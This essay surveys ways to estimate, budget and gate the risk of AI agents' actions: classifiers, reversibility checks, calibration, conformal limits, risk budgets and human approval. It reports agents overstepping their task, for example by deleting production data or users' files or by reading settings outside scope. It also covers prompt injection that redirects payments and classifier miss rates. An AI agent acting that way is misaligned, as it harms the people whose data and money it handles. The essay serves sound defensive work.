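Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because it needs constant configuration and some tasks require network or host access. Its own product, Cowork, originally ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine, and Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. If someone mostly manages cloud servers, their agent needs the network and passwords to do anything useful, so a sandbox on their laptop protects the local files, which they worry about least.

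Fixed limits also can't account for what the user meant. A rule can block the deletion of all shared branches or none, but it can't distinguish the ones the user meant by "old branches", which a classifier can at least try to do.

The two sides have since moved closer. By May 2026, Anthropic was recommending designing the containment first and then steering the model's behaviour. In November, Willison wrote that the model-based checks in Claude Code and Codex "appear to work well", but that they still depend on a model judging each action correctly. He was releasing his own prototype sandboxes, and argued that people who use cheaper models should be especially worried about safety, because those models make more mistakes and are easier to manipulate.

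Willison's position seems right for the worst harms. If an agent tried to delete the production database once a year and a classifier missed 1 in 10 such attempts (invented figures), the firm would face a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing it, a hundred times its limit. Removing the agent's access would prevent this without a classifier. For smaller harms that come with useful access, such as deleting a colleague's branch, a person or a model has to judge each case. OpenAI's automatic reviewer does this only for actions that need approval. If the agent ruins files inside the workspace, recovery depends on version control and backups.

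## Estimating the risk of a single action

After containment, a system still has to judge the actions an agent can take. For each proposed action it needs the probability that the action is wrong and the severity of the harm if it is. Four methods are in use or under study:

| Method | Inputs | Output | Cost per action | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes | Type of action and its reversibility | A class, such as "irreversible" | Almost nothing once someone has written the list | Treats test data and live data alike |
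| The agent's own judgement | Everything the agent has seen | A decision, sometimes with reasons | Little or nothing | Repeats the agent's mistake, or never considers the risk |
| A separate model | The request, the history and the proposed action | Allow or block, or a score | Usually an extra model call | Misses harm that looks authorized |
| Prediction over several steps | The same, with the history condensed | Pass, hold or block | About 25 milliseconds for DreamGuard | False alarms on unfamiliar tasks |

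### Fixed classes and reversibility

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: reading, reversible changes, changes that someone can compensate for at a cost, and irreversible changes. It estimates severity separately by multiplying a fixed value for each tool by a factor for the number of records or the amount of money involved.

In one simulation, 33% of runs without any checks included a seriously harmful mistake. A fixed-class rule that double-checked every change reduced this to 15%. Other rules ranked actions by a score and gave the highest-ranked ones the strongest check available, such as a sandbox for reversible changes or human approval for irreversible ones. Ranking by probability alone left 15% of runs with a seriously harmful mistake, compared with 6% for probability times severity and 4% for severity alone.

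This suggests that a rough idea of severity is more useful than a good estimate of probability, at least for preventing the worst mistakes. But this result depends on assumptions about how well each check works, including that human approval removes 96% of mistakes. People who approve requests without reading them would catch far fewer.

The same action can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) handles this with two layers of knowledge. A person writes the first layer, which lists whether and how each tool's effect can be undone: exactly, only under certain conditions, with some loss such as a cancellation fee, or not at all. The second layer describes the system's current state. POLAR rebuilds this layer at every turn from the database and past tool calls, so it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

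Before allowing a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8 or no sequence exists. This needs no extra model calls, but someone has to write the first layer for every new set of tools.

Tests of POLAR covered six models handling simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, including four of the six for the airline. In the retail tests, scores mostly fell, and POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have wanted.

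It isn't clear that the search for undo steps helped. In one test on airline tasks, no exact undo steps existed, so a version that recognized only those blocked nearly every change. That version raised the task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm.

POLAR's score covers only whether someone could undo an action, and the handwritten layer can be wrong about that. In the PocketOS case, that layer might have listed "restore the backup" as the way to undo deleting a volume. The score would have been correct only if the second layer had shown that the backups were in the same volume.

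### The agent's own judgement

An agent can assess its own actions cheaply, but it may not use what it knows. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran agents on 144 simulated tasks and collected 328 distinct transcripts in which an agent did something risky. They turned each transcript into three tests:

- Knowledge: the model reads a short summary, such as "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance", and says whether the action is risky.
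- Recognition: the model reads the full transcript and answers the same question.
- Action: the model takes over as the agent just before the risky step. It passes only if another model gives its next actions the top safety score.

| Model | Knowledge | Recognition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
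| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |

The design probably exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on knowledge and recognition. The cases also came from runs where an agent had already gone wrong, so the action scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary tasks.

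In the action test, agents told only to complete the task had an average pass rate of 14% across eight models. Adding safety instructions raised the average to 45%, and having the same model review each proposed action, using a general summary of the situation, raised it to 69%. The models could often recognize the danger, but usually only when prompted to look for it.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 1,249 situations. The leading models acted unsafely 5–7% of the time when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and 27–40% of the time when there was none and they should have asked, refused or suggested something else. The most common unsafe pattern across all the models was to carry out the request without mentioning the risk.

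These percentages aren't comparable with those of Tang and colleagues because the cases and scoring differ. GPT-5.4 is also older than GPT-5.6, the model that deleted users' files. Still, the newer models, like the older ones, tend to overlook risks nobody has pointed out.

When Shang and colleagues changed scenarios so that nobody would review the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe model responses became unsafe. An agent's judgement may therefore be least reliable when the agent works unattended and its owner most depends on that judgement.

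### A separate model

A separate model can check for danger without also having to finish the task. Auto mode's classifier works this way, and Anthropic says it adds a small number of tokens to each tool call. gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions, or about 9 misses. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

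The classifier has two stages. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but its false alarm rate was 8.5%. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test that found a far higher miss rate of 81%. The testers wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, varying how specific and how dangerous they were. A Claude model labelled the resulting 253 actions, with some human checking. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did. A miss rate depends heavily on the test cases, so a company should measure it on requests like its own.

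Whether an action is dangerous can also depend on permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents models with the same operation under four states of authorization. Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in only 4 of 24 linked pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. A small classifier may therefore detect a dangerous command but fail to account for whether it was authorized.

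Some models give a score instead of a verdict. *CORA* (2026) trains a small scoring model for agents that operate phones. Harmful examples are rare, so it gives them extra weight in training, which inflates the scores. If each harmful example counted ten times, an action with a 1% chance of harm would score about 9%. The scores can still rank actions, but they need correction before anyone uses them as probabilities.

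*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), which is unrelated to AURA-Eval, uses a language model to score an action on several kinds of risk, then averages the scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Its sample thresholds approve any action that averages below 30. An average can hide one severe risk. For example, an action that scores 100 for data loss and 10 on nine other equally weighted risks averages 19. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, which should flag this case, but someone who used only the average would approve the action.

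### Predicting several steps ahead

Some harm builds up through actions that each look innocent. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to another folder and later create a public link to it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes a system designed to detect such sequences.

DreamGuard keeps a running numerical summary of everything the agent has done and seen. When the agent proposes an action, DreamGuard predicts how the summary would change and computes two scores from the prediction. The first score estimates whether the action itself is harmful, and the second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. DreamGuard blocks the action if the first score is high, and holds it if the combined evidence of harm is strong. The average check takes 25 milliseconds, while a rival system that has a language model reason about each action takes five to seven seconds.

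DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a collection of agent runs. In tests on that collection, it stopped 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Both rates are multiples of 1/27 for every system tested, which suggests that the test had only about 27 runs of each kind. On three other collections, DreamGuard caught 74–77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones. The researchers set its thresholds on SafetyDrift alone and suggest readjusting them for each new use.

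One published example raises doubts about what counts as harm. An agent was updating a vulnerable software package. Its combined score stayed below 0.35 for seven steps, then jumped to 0.92 when the agent tried to contact the public Python package index. SafetyDrift labels that request hazardous, but many programmers would consider it a normal part of the job. DreamGuard's scores also don't estimate how severe the harm would be.

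For actions on local files, a system can sometimes observe the consequences instead of predicting them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems in a setup that rolls back blocked commands and tells the agent why they were blocked. Rollback doesn't work for a payment or for a deletion on someone else's server.

### When the agent mistakes the target

All four methods can fail if the agent understands the command but not what it will affect. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. In a test described in *SNARE* (2026), Claude Code opened a settings file outside its task and copied the address of a production database into a migration script. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives the example of an agent that may choose the wrong person when asked to grant delivery access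 to "Alice Smith".

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database called "test-2". There is a 2% chance that another team uses it, and deleting it would then cause a $200,000 loss (invented figures). The expected loss is $4,000, but a scorer that relies on the label "test" would put it near zero.

Looking up the database's owner and recent connections takes much less work than building a better scorer. These checks change nothing, so an agent can run them before every deletion. Zhang and colleagues include a similar step in their design, rereading information that may be out of date, but they didn't test it.

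Tests can also understate this problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, warns that stating the permitted scope in the prompt changes what a test measures. The agent then only has to match its actions to the text. Real users rarely list what is off-limits, so such a test probably underestimates the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Checking whether the scores are right

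A risk score is calibrated if actions with a given score go wrong as often as the score implies. Of 1,000 actions scored at 1%, about ten should go wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Actions | Expected failures | Actual failures | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 38 | The scores are too low |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | Consistent with the score |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | Almost nothing |

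Chance alone could easily produce from 4 to 17 failures in the 1% row. In the last row, even if the true risk were ten times the score, the chance of seeing no failures would still be 37%. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 such actions without a failure, which would take the small firm 375 years at 800 irreversible actions a year.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit in their simulation. With a cautious formula and 40,000 records, they couldn't certify an average loss below 1.4% of the maximum, although the true average was under 0.5%.

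Developers can correct scores by comparing them with past outcomes. *NEXUS* (2026) reduced its calibration error about 6.5-fold this way, though apparently on only about 64 synthetic plans. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a similar correction reduced the error by 94.5%, but skipping it raised the share of runs with serious harm by only 1.2 percentage points. A correct ranking is mostly enough for choosing which actions to check, but comparing an action with a numerical limit requires an accurate probability.

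Calibration isn't enough by itself. A scorer that gave every action the average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give dangerous and harmless actions the same score. Past outcomes are also weak evidence about prompt injection, because an attacker can look for actions whose risk the scorer underestimates.

### Building an estimate from failure paths

A risk too rare to measure directly can sometimes be estimated by splitting it into steps that fail often enough to measure. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database in 1 of 100 deletions, a classifier misses 1 in 10 of these mistakes, and 1 in 100 restorations from backup fails. If the failures are independent, multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 100,000 risk of permanent loss per deletion. Each rate can be estimated with hundreds or thousands of trials.

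Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a more general version. They trace how a failure spreads through seven layers of a system, such as its data, its computations and its actions on the outside world. They then compute

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

where F is the frequency of the threat, R is how easily it can reach the system, E is how exploitable the system is, S is the severity of the final harm, and A is how much the failure spreads. K is the effectiveness of the safeguards: the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them. The researchers calculate K from a model in which a system moves between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic.

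The researchers apply the formula to a warehouse robot, which gets a risk score of 2,563,283, and to an agent that processes loan documents, which gets 966,412. These precise-looking scores come from default values supplied with their software. The researchers say the scores aren't calibrated to money or physical harm, and they leave replacing "expert-assigned values" with measurements to future work.

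The comparison between the two systems depends almost entirely on the assumed values for severity and spread. The robot's score is 2.65 times the agent's, and the product of its severity and spread is 2.64 times as large, so the other inputs nearly cancel out. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations of each case, and the averages were close to the calculated scores. The simulations check the arithmetic but not the inputs, because they use the same assumptions.

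The definition of K is still useful because a company can measure K for some safeguards. In the earlier backup example, a separate backup reduced the yearly chance of permanent loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000, so its K is 50. A backup in the same volume has a K of 1, which means it gives no benefit. K also depends on the kind of harm, so even the separate backup has a K of 1 against a leak.

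## Dividing the allowed risk among actions

Once each action has an estimated risk, a company can turn its yearly limit into a risk budget. The software subtracts each action's estimated risk from the budget before the action runs. If the next action's estimated risk exceeds what is left, the agent stops or passes the decision to a person. A risk budget can run out before anything has gone wrong because it tracks estimated risk, unlike an error budget, which counts failures.

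Some limits called risk budgets don't cap an agent's total risk. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, lists a risk budget alongside budgets for tool calls, text and time. As written, though, the risk limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that makes a thousand changes could take the full allowed risk a thousand times.

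### The sum rule

Suppose an agent takes n actions in a year, and action i has probability pᵢ of causing a serious harm. Each action adds pᵢ to the expected number of harms, so the expected number for the year is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. In any year with at least one harm, the number of harms is 1 or more. The chance of such a year therefore can't be larger than the expected number:

chance of at least one harm ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

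This sum rule is known as Boole's inequality. It holds even if the mistakes are linked, because links change how the harms cluster but not how many to expect. In the earlier example of 1,000 folder deletions, the sum is 5%, which is just above the true chance of a loss if the mistakes are independent and a thousand times the chance if they all happen together or not at all.

The expected number of losses is 0.05 in both cases, which makes it convenient to budget, but the company still needs its separate limit on simultaneous losses.

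An agent chooses each action in light of earlier results, so nobody can list the year's risks in advance. The rule still works if each action's risk is calculated given everything that has happened so far, and the sum of these risks never exceeds the allowed total.

### An office agent's budget

Suppose an office agent takes 50,000 actions a year and may cause at most 0.01 expected serious losses, or one a century on average. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An equal share would be 0.01 ÷ 50,000, or 2 in 10 million per action. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), a paper on planning safe paths, calls an equal split simple but generally conservative. Here it would reserve 90% of the budget for 45,000 actions that hardly need it, such as edits to backed-up files in a sandbox. The company charges those nothing and divides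 the budget between the rest:

| Kind of action | Number a year | Share of the budget | Allowance per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained and reversible | 45,000 | 0 | None |
| Payments | 500 | 0.005 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Other commands | 4,500 | 0.005 | About 1.1 in a million |

The zero in the first row is justified only for actions that the company has shown can't reach anything seriously valuable. If each action in that row had even a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm, together they would add 0.0045 to the total risk, which is nearly half the budget.

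Suppose one command, a bulk change to the customer database, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious loss. That is as much risk as 900 ordinary commands carry, and it uses a fifth of the commands' share. The other 4,499 commands are left with about 0.89 in a million each. If the bulk change had a 1 in 200 chance, it would use the whole share, and every other command that year would need a person's approval. Taking a snapshot first is better than lowering the risk allowed for the other commands. If restoring the snapshot fails 1 time in 50, independently of the agent's mistake, the risk of a serious loss falls to 1 in 50,000, equal to that of 18 ordinary commands.

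One objection to a risk budget is that bad estimates make it meaningless. Suppose the scorer rates ten commands at 1 in a million each when their true risk is 1 in 1,000 each. By its estimates, they use only 0.1% of the yearly budget, but they actually add 0.01 expected losses, which is the entire budget. The budget also makes such errors more harmful than if actions were allowed at random, because it blocks actions whose risk the scorer overestimates and allows those whose risk it underestimates.

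One partial remedy is to assign a minimum risk to any command that can reach valuable data, whatever its score, much as IEC caps the reliability anyone may claim. With a minimum of 1 in 100,000, the 4,500 commands would add up to 0.045, nine times their share. The company would have to contain most of them or admit that it can't support a limit as low as 0.01. That seems fair, since the lower figure depended on estimates nobody could check.

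### Spending risk where it is most useful

Engineers faced the same problem in controlling vehicles and robots. Chance-constrained planning is the search for the best plan whose probability of failure stays under a limit. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams studied systems in which random disturbances have no upper bound, so no plan can be free of risk. They limited the chance of breaking at least one constraint over the whole plan, and split that limit among the constraints.

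Ono and Williams give the example of a race car, which can take a corner faster by following a riskier path. A good plan might therefore leave a narrow safety margin at the corner and a wide one where it adds little time. Their method has two stages, one that adjusts how much risk each part of the plan gets and one that finds the best controls for that division. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares dividing risk to allocating any other limited resource.

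The office agent's even split between payments and commands is likewise only a starting point. If holding a payment for a day disrupts almost nothing at the company, but blocking a command interrupts an hour of work, some of the risk allowed for payments should go to commands instead. The split is right when shifting a little more risk in either direction would no longer reduce the total disruption.

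A constrained Markov decision process applies the same idea to decisions made one at a time. It describes a task as a series of states, in which each action brings a reward, a cost and a new state. The planner looks for the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected reward while keeping the expected total cost under a limit. If each serious loss has a cost of 1, the office agent's limit is 0.01.

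Tech Briefs describes a related method that Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata developed for NASA. It converts a limit on the chance of failure into a penalty on risk, so that standard planning algorithms can handle it. Choosing an arbitrary large penalty for failure wouldn't guarantee that the chance of failure stays under the limit.

These methods need a usable model of what can go wrong. Ono and Williams assumed that disturbances follow a bell curve, which is often reasonable for wind or sensor noise, but nobody has a comparable curve for a language model's mistakes.

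### A budget for the worst outcomes

An action can have a low average cost even though a few of its possible outcomes are very bad. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, budget for those outcomes instead of the average. For each proposed action, their system samples 200 possible outputs, gives each one a cost and sorts the costs from lowest to highest. It then takes a weighted average of the top 11, from the 190th to the 200th:

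M = w₁₉₀c₁₉₀ + w₁₉₁c₁₉₁ + … + w₂₀₀c₂₀₀

The weights w add up to 1 and increase slightly with the loss. If 189 outputs each have a loss of 1 and the other 11 each have a loss of 15 (invented figures), the plain average is 1.77, but the tail risk M is 15.

The whole task starts with a budget of 20, and the system subtracts the cost of each step taken. It compares M with what remains:

- If M is smaller, the step goes ahead.
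- If M equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the task then ends. This should be rare, since two computed numbers seldom match exactly.
- If M is larger, the system rejects the step, returns to the state before it and tries a different action. After a few failed attempts (three, for example) it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

The system checks a step against the tail of its possible losses, but afterwards it subtracts from the budget only the loss from the output the step actually produced. A risky step that turns out well therefore leaves most of the budget for later steps.

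The researchers tested the system on simulated attacks against agents built on four large models, the newest being GPT-5.2. On average, it reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the user's request, from 77% to 45%. For attacks planted in tool outputs, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. With the system, agents completed about as many tasks when nobody attacked them (64%, compared with 62% without it), but needed 2.34 times as much computation.

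When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with a plain average, direct attacks succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defence. This supports their choice of measure. Removing the weights raised the success rate to about 63%, which is hard to explain because the largest weight under the published formula is only 5% above the smallest.

The budget of 20 is in units of the system's own scores, so it doesn't correspond to any number of losses a year. The researchers tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 and chose one that balanced safety against completed tasks. Under the rule-based part of the scoring, a critical irreversible action scores at least 26.4, which always exceeds the budget. But a low-risk read scores at least 0.4, so 50 harmless reads could use up the budget. That may be acceptable for a short task, but the office agent would use up its budget on the first morning.

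The researchers also tested the effect of bad estimates by randomly altering 10% of the scores. Direct attacks succeeded slightly more often (45.6%, up from 45.2%), and task completion without attacks fell by about 4 percentage points. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples. The test doesn't cover a scorer that consistently underrates one kind of command, which would be wrong in all 200 samples.

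### Limits calibrated on past cases

Conformal risk control can enforce a limit even if the risk scores aren't accurate probabilities. It uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a threshold, and the agent may take any action that scores at or below it. For each possible threshold, the method counts the harmful past cases it would have allowed, then chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful cases allowed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

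where n is the number of past cases and α is the limit. The extra 1 covers the possibility that the next case is harmful and gets through. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the search depends on harm moving in one direction. Here, raising the threshold can allow more harm but never less.

With 499 past cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold can allow at most four harmful ones, because (4 + 1) ÷ 500 is exactly 1%. The next case then has at most a 1% chance, on average, of being harmful and allowed. This mathematical guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the cases would have been equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lower the threshold, so the agent has to stop more often for harmless actions.

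With n past cases, the formula can't support a limit below 1 ÷ (n + 1), because the extra 1 alone would exceed it. For the office agent's payments, a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 past payments with known outcomes. Its commands need about 900,000 past cases. Either set would take 200 years to collect. The method is practical for limits of around 1%, and containment is still needed for the rarest losses.

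The effect of a percentage limit also depends on which actions count toward the total. *CORA*, the system for phone agents, applies the method to whole actions and describes a 1% limit as allowing at most 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful. But the formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If it blocks half of them, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

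The rate of harm can also be low per action but high per task. If one of a task's 100 actions leaks a private file, only 1% of the actions are harmful, but the task has still caused a leak. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) replayed 984 recorded runs from each of two small models on simulated tasks, some containing planted instructions. A threshold based on the rate per action kept that rate within its limit, but at three of the four settings shown, as many runs ended in harm as with no guard (13.3% at two settings and 22.5% at the third).

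Thresholds calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the limit. The per-action method also had less information, since it saw only the current action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using runs rather than actions as the unit. The arithmetic in the leak example doesn't depend on this comparison. Yu and colleagues also count a harm even if someone later repairs it, as the European payment rules do with recovered fraud.

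### Stricter limits for the payee than for the message

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) divides the risk among the fields of a single action. Text from an email can properly influence the body of an agent's reply, but when the agent pays an invoice, hidden text in the email must not determine the payee, because the money would go to whoever wrote that text. The payee field therefore needs a much stricter limit on outside influence than a message body.

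A single error limit for all fields can allow a much higher error rate in some of them. In the researchers' tests, "target" fields such as recipients and accounts made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% would allow about 8% of them to be wrong (1% ÷ 0.12) if every other field was right. In one set of tests with an overall limit of 10%, attackers had changed 2.9% of the fields that got through, but every target field they attacked got through.

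The researchers instead calibrate a separate threshold for each role a field can have. They had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough to support a 1% limit. Passwords and other credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 fields per model in any calibration set, so the lowest possible limit for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands, but the guarantee then covers only the group as a whole, and the risk for credentials could still be higher than the group average.

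The method stopped every attack in the main comparison, where 39.7% succeeded with no defence, but at a high price:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on an earlier system | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| Separate limit for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The completion figures are for an agent that abandons any call containing a blocked field. If the system instead restores a trusted value, such as the account number the user gave, completion rises to 25.2% with the separate limits and 32.3% with the fixed threshold. Many companies might reasonably use the fixed threshold for small payments and the separate limits for large ones.

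Attackers can also break the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. The limit on violations was 2%, but when the researchers removed the attacker's exact wording from the text the detector could compare, the fixed threshold let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate limits on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the new attack, which may have to come from the first victims.

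The separate limits held without recalibration in eight tests with new models or attacks. Rahman and colleagues rightly call this an observation, not a guarantee. When conditions change, their guaranteed bound is the limit plus the full statistical distance between old and new cases. If that distance is 10 percentage points (an invented figure), a 2% limit guarantees only that the risk is at most 12%.

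### Pricing each action against a safe default

In Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, the model is insurance. Each action has a safe default, fixed in advance, that keeps the same intention but commits the user to less. Instead of paying an invoice, the agent drafts the payment for approval. Instead of deleting a table from a database, it records the proposed deletion. The price of an action, which Chen calls a toll, is

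toll = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default

The risk measure can give extra weight to large losses, but a plain average is enough to show the idea. In an invented example, paying an invoice carries an expected loss of $30, and the default, leaving it as a draft, carries $10 because of late fees. The toll is the difference, $20. The operator has to choose the default before seeing the toll, because a riskier default would make the toll smaller.

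*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) turns this into a working system. Before each action, the system reserves the estimated loss plus a safety margin. If the reserve exceeds the remaining budget, the system takes the safe default or asks a person. By the sum rule, if each of 100 reserves has a 99.95% chance of covering its action's loss, the chance of any shortfall is at most 5%. This again assumes well-calibrated margins, and Chen warns that ordinary conformal calibration can fail when the agent adapts to the reserve amounts.

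The system also addresses the problem of splitting, in which a large job passes as many small ones. An early version exempted small payments, so an agent could issue ten $50 coupons with no reserve, although a single $500 refund required 675 units and exceeded the budget of 500. The revised version prices the running total E for each customer over a period:

Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

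Each payment costs the increase in Φ that it causes. The first coupon is free and the other nine cost 75 each, for a total of 675, which equals the refund. In general, when each price is the change in Φ, the intermediate values cancel and the total is the final value minus the initial one.

Equal prices aren't quite enough, because the agent could still issue seven coupons, worth $350 in total, before the budget ran out. Chen therefore has the system price the whole bundle before issuing any of it, which works only if the system can detect that more coupons are coming. The cancellation also applies only within one boundary, such as one customer over one period, so an agent could avoid it by spreading payments over several accounts belonging to the same person.

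Chen tested the system on 360 recorded runs of database work, replaying each with different budgets. With a budget of 6,250 units, no run deleted a table, and the average loss was $227. With 4% more, 6,500 units, the budget was just enough to cover the reserve required for a deletion. At that level, 53% of runs deleted a table, and the average loss rose to $947, most of the way to the roughly $1,075 lost with no budget limit.

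Live tests with three models showed the same pattern. Some runs involved a table that looked unused but was still needed, and deleting it cost $1,350. A budget of 500 prevented the loss every time. At 6,500, two GPT models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The larger budget covered the deletion, so the system allowed it even though it was a mistake.

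A leftover risk budget may encourage more risk-taking, just as some departments buy furniture at the end of the financial year to use up their money. Chen's tests don't show this, because the models also deleted the table when there was no budget. It seems more likely with people, who may approve a doubtful job in December because half the year's allowance remains. Unused allowance should therefore expire, and every action should be worth its risk even when the budget could cover it. If the office agent's bulk change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a $500,000 database, its expected cost is $500, which is too much to save someone ten minutes.

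## Deciding whether to proceed, ask or stop

When an action would exceed the risk budget, or a check flags it, the agent can ask a person. Asking takes that person's time and prevents harm only if they notice what is wrong. A confirmation policy, the written rules for when an agent must get the user's approval, should therefore consider the reviewer's time and ability to spot problems as well as the action itself.

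### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an action is worth B to the user, has probability p of being wrong, and causes a loss L if it is. Asking about it costs c, mostly in lost time, and the reviewer catches a share h of wrong actions. The agent's three options are then worth roughly:

- Proceed: B − pL
- Ask: B − (1 − h)pL − c
- Stop: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking is better than proceeding when

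h × p × L > c

If a wrong action would lose $50,000 and each question to a reviewer costs 50 cents (invented figures), asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when the chance that the action is wrong is above 1 in 100,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong actions, the average in a study by Anthropic, asking is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 7 in 100,000.

An agent should ask less often when its reviewer misses most mistakes, but it should also stop more often. The office agent's bulk change to the customer database carried an expected loss of $500. Asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would cut that by $68, far more than the question costs, but only to $432. If the change saves $10 of work, the agent should stop. Even with a reviewer who caught 95% of mistakes, the expected loss would be $25, which is still more than the change saves.

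Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If they refuse a share f of them, each question costs about c + fB. With a 10% refusal rate and an action worth $10 (also an invented figure), the cost per question rises from 50 cents to about $1.50.

Robotics researchers use similar rules. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that diagnoses a fault correctly 40% of the time. Its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks first, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses fall to 3.0 and 4.8, and it should act instead. Because the choice depends on the robot's own accuracy, a robot that overestimates its accuracy will ask too rarely.

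The threshold depends heavily on the assumed costs. With the example costs in *CATWAY* (2026), a robot facing an instruction that is either clear or unsafe should carry it out if the chance that it's unsafe is below about 5%. That threshold would be far too lenient if an unsafe action would lose $50,000 and asking a question would cost 50 cents.

Often the agent can find the answer itself, for instance by looking up who owns a database. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before it asks a busy person. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60.

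### How often people catch dangerous actions

The 13.6% figure comes from a study that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

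Only 143 testers refused the dangerous command, while auto mode's classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

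Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that auto mode is safer than manual approval. The testers were working outside their own codebases, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. Someone working on their company's only database would probably read requests more carefully. The drop over long sessions may partly reflect a change in the mix of testers, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily.

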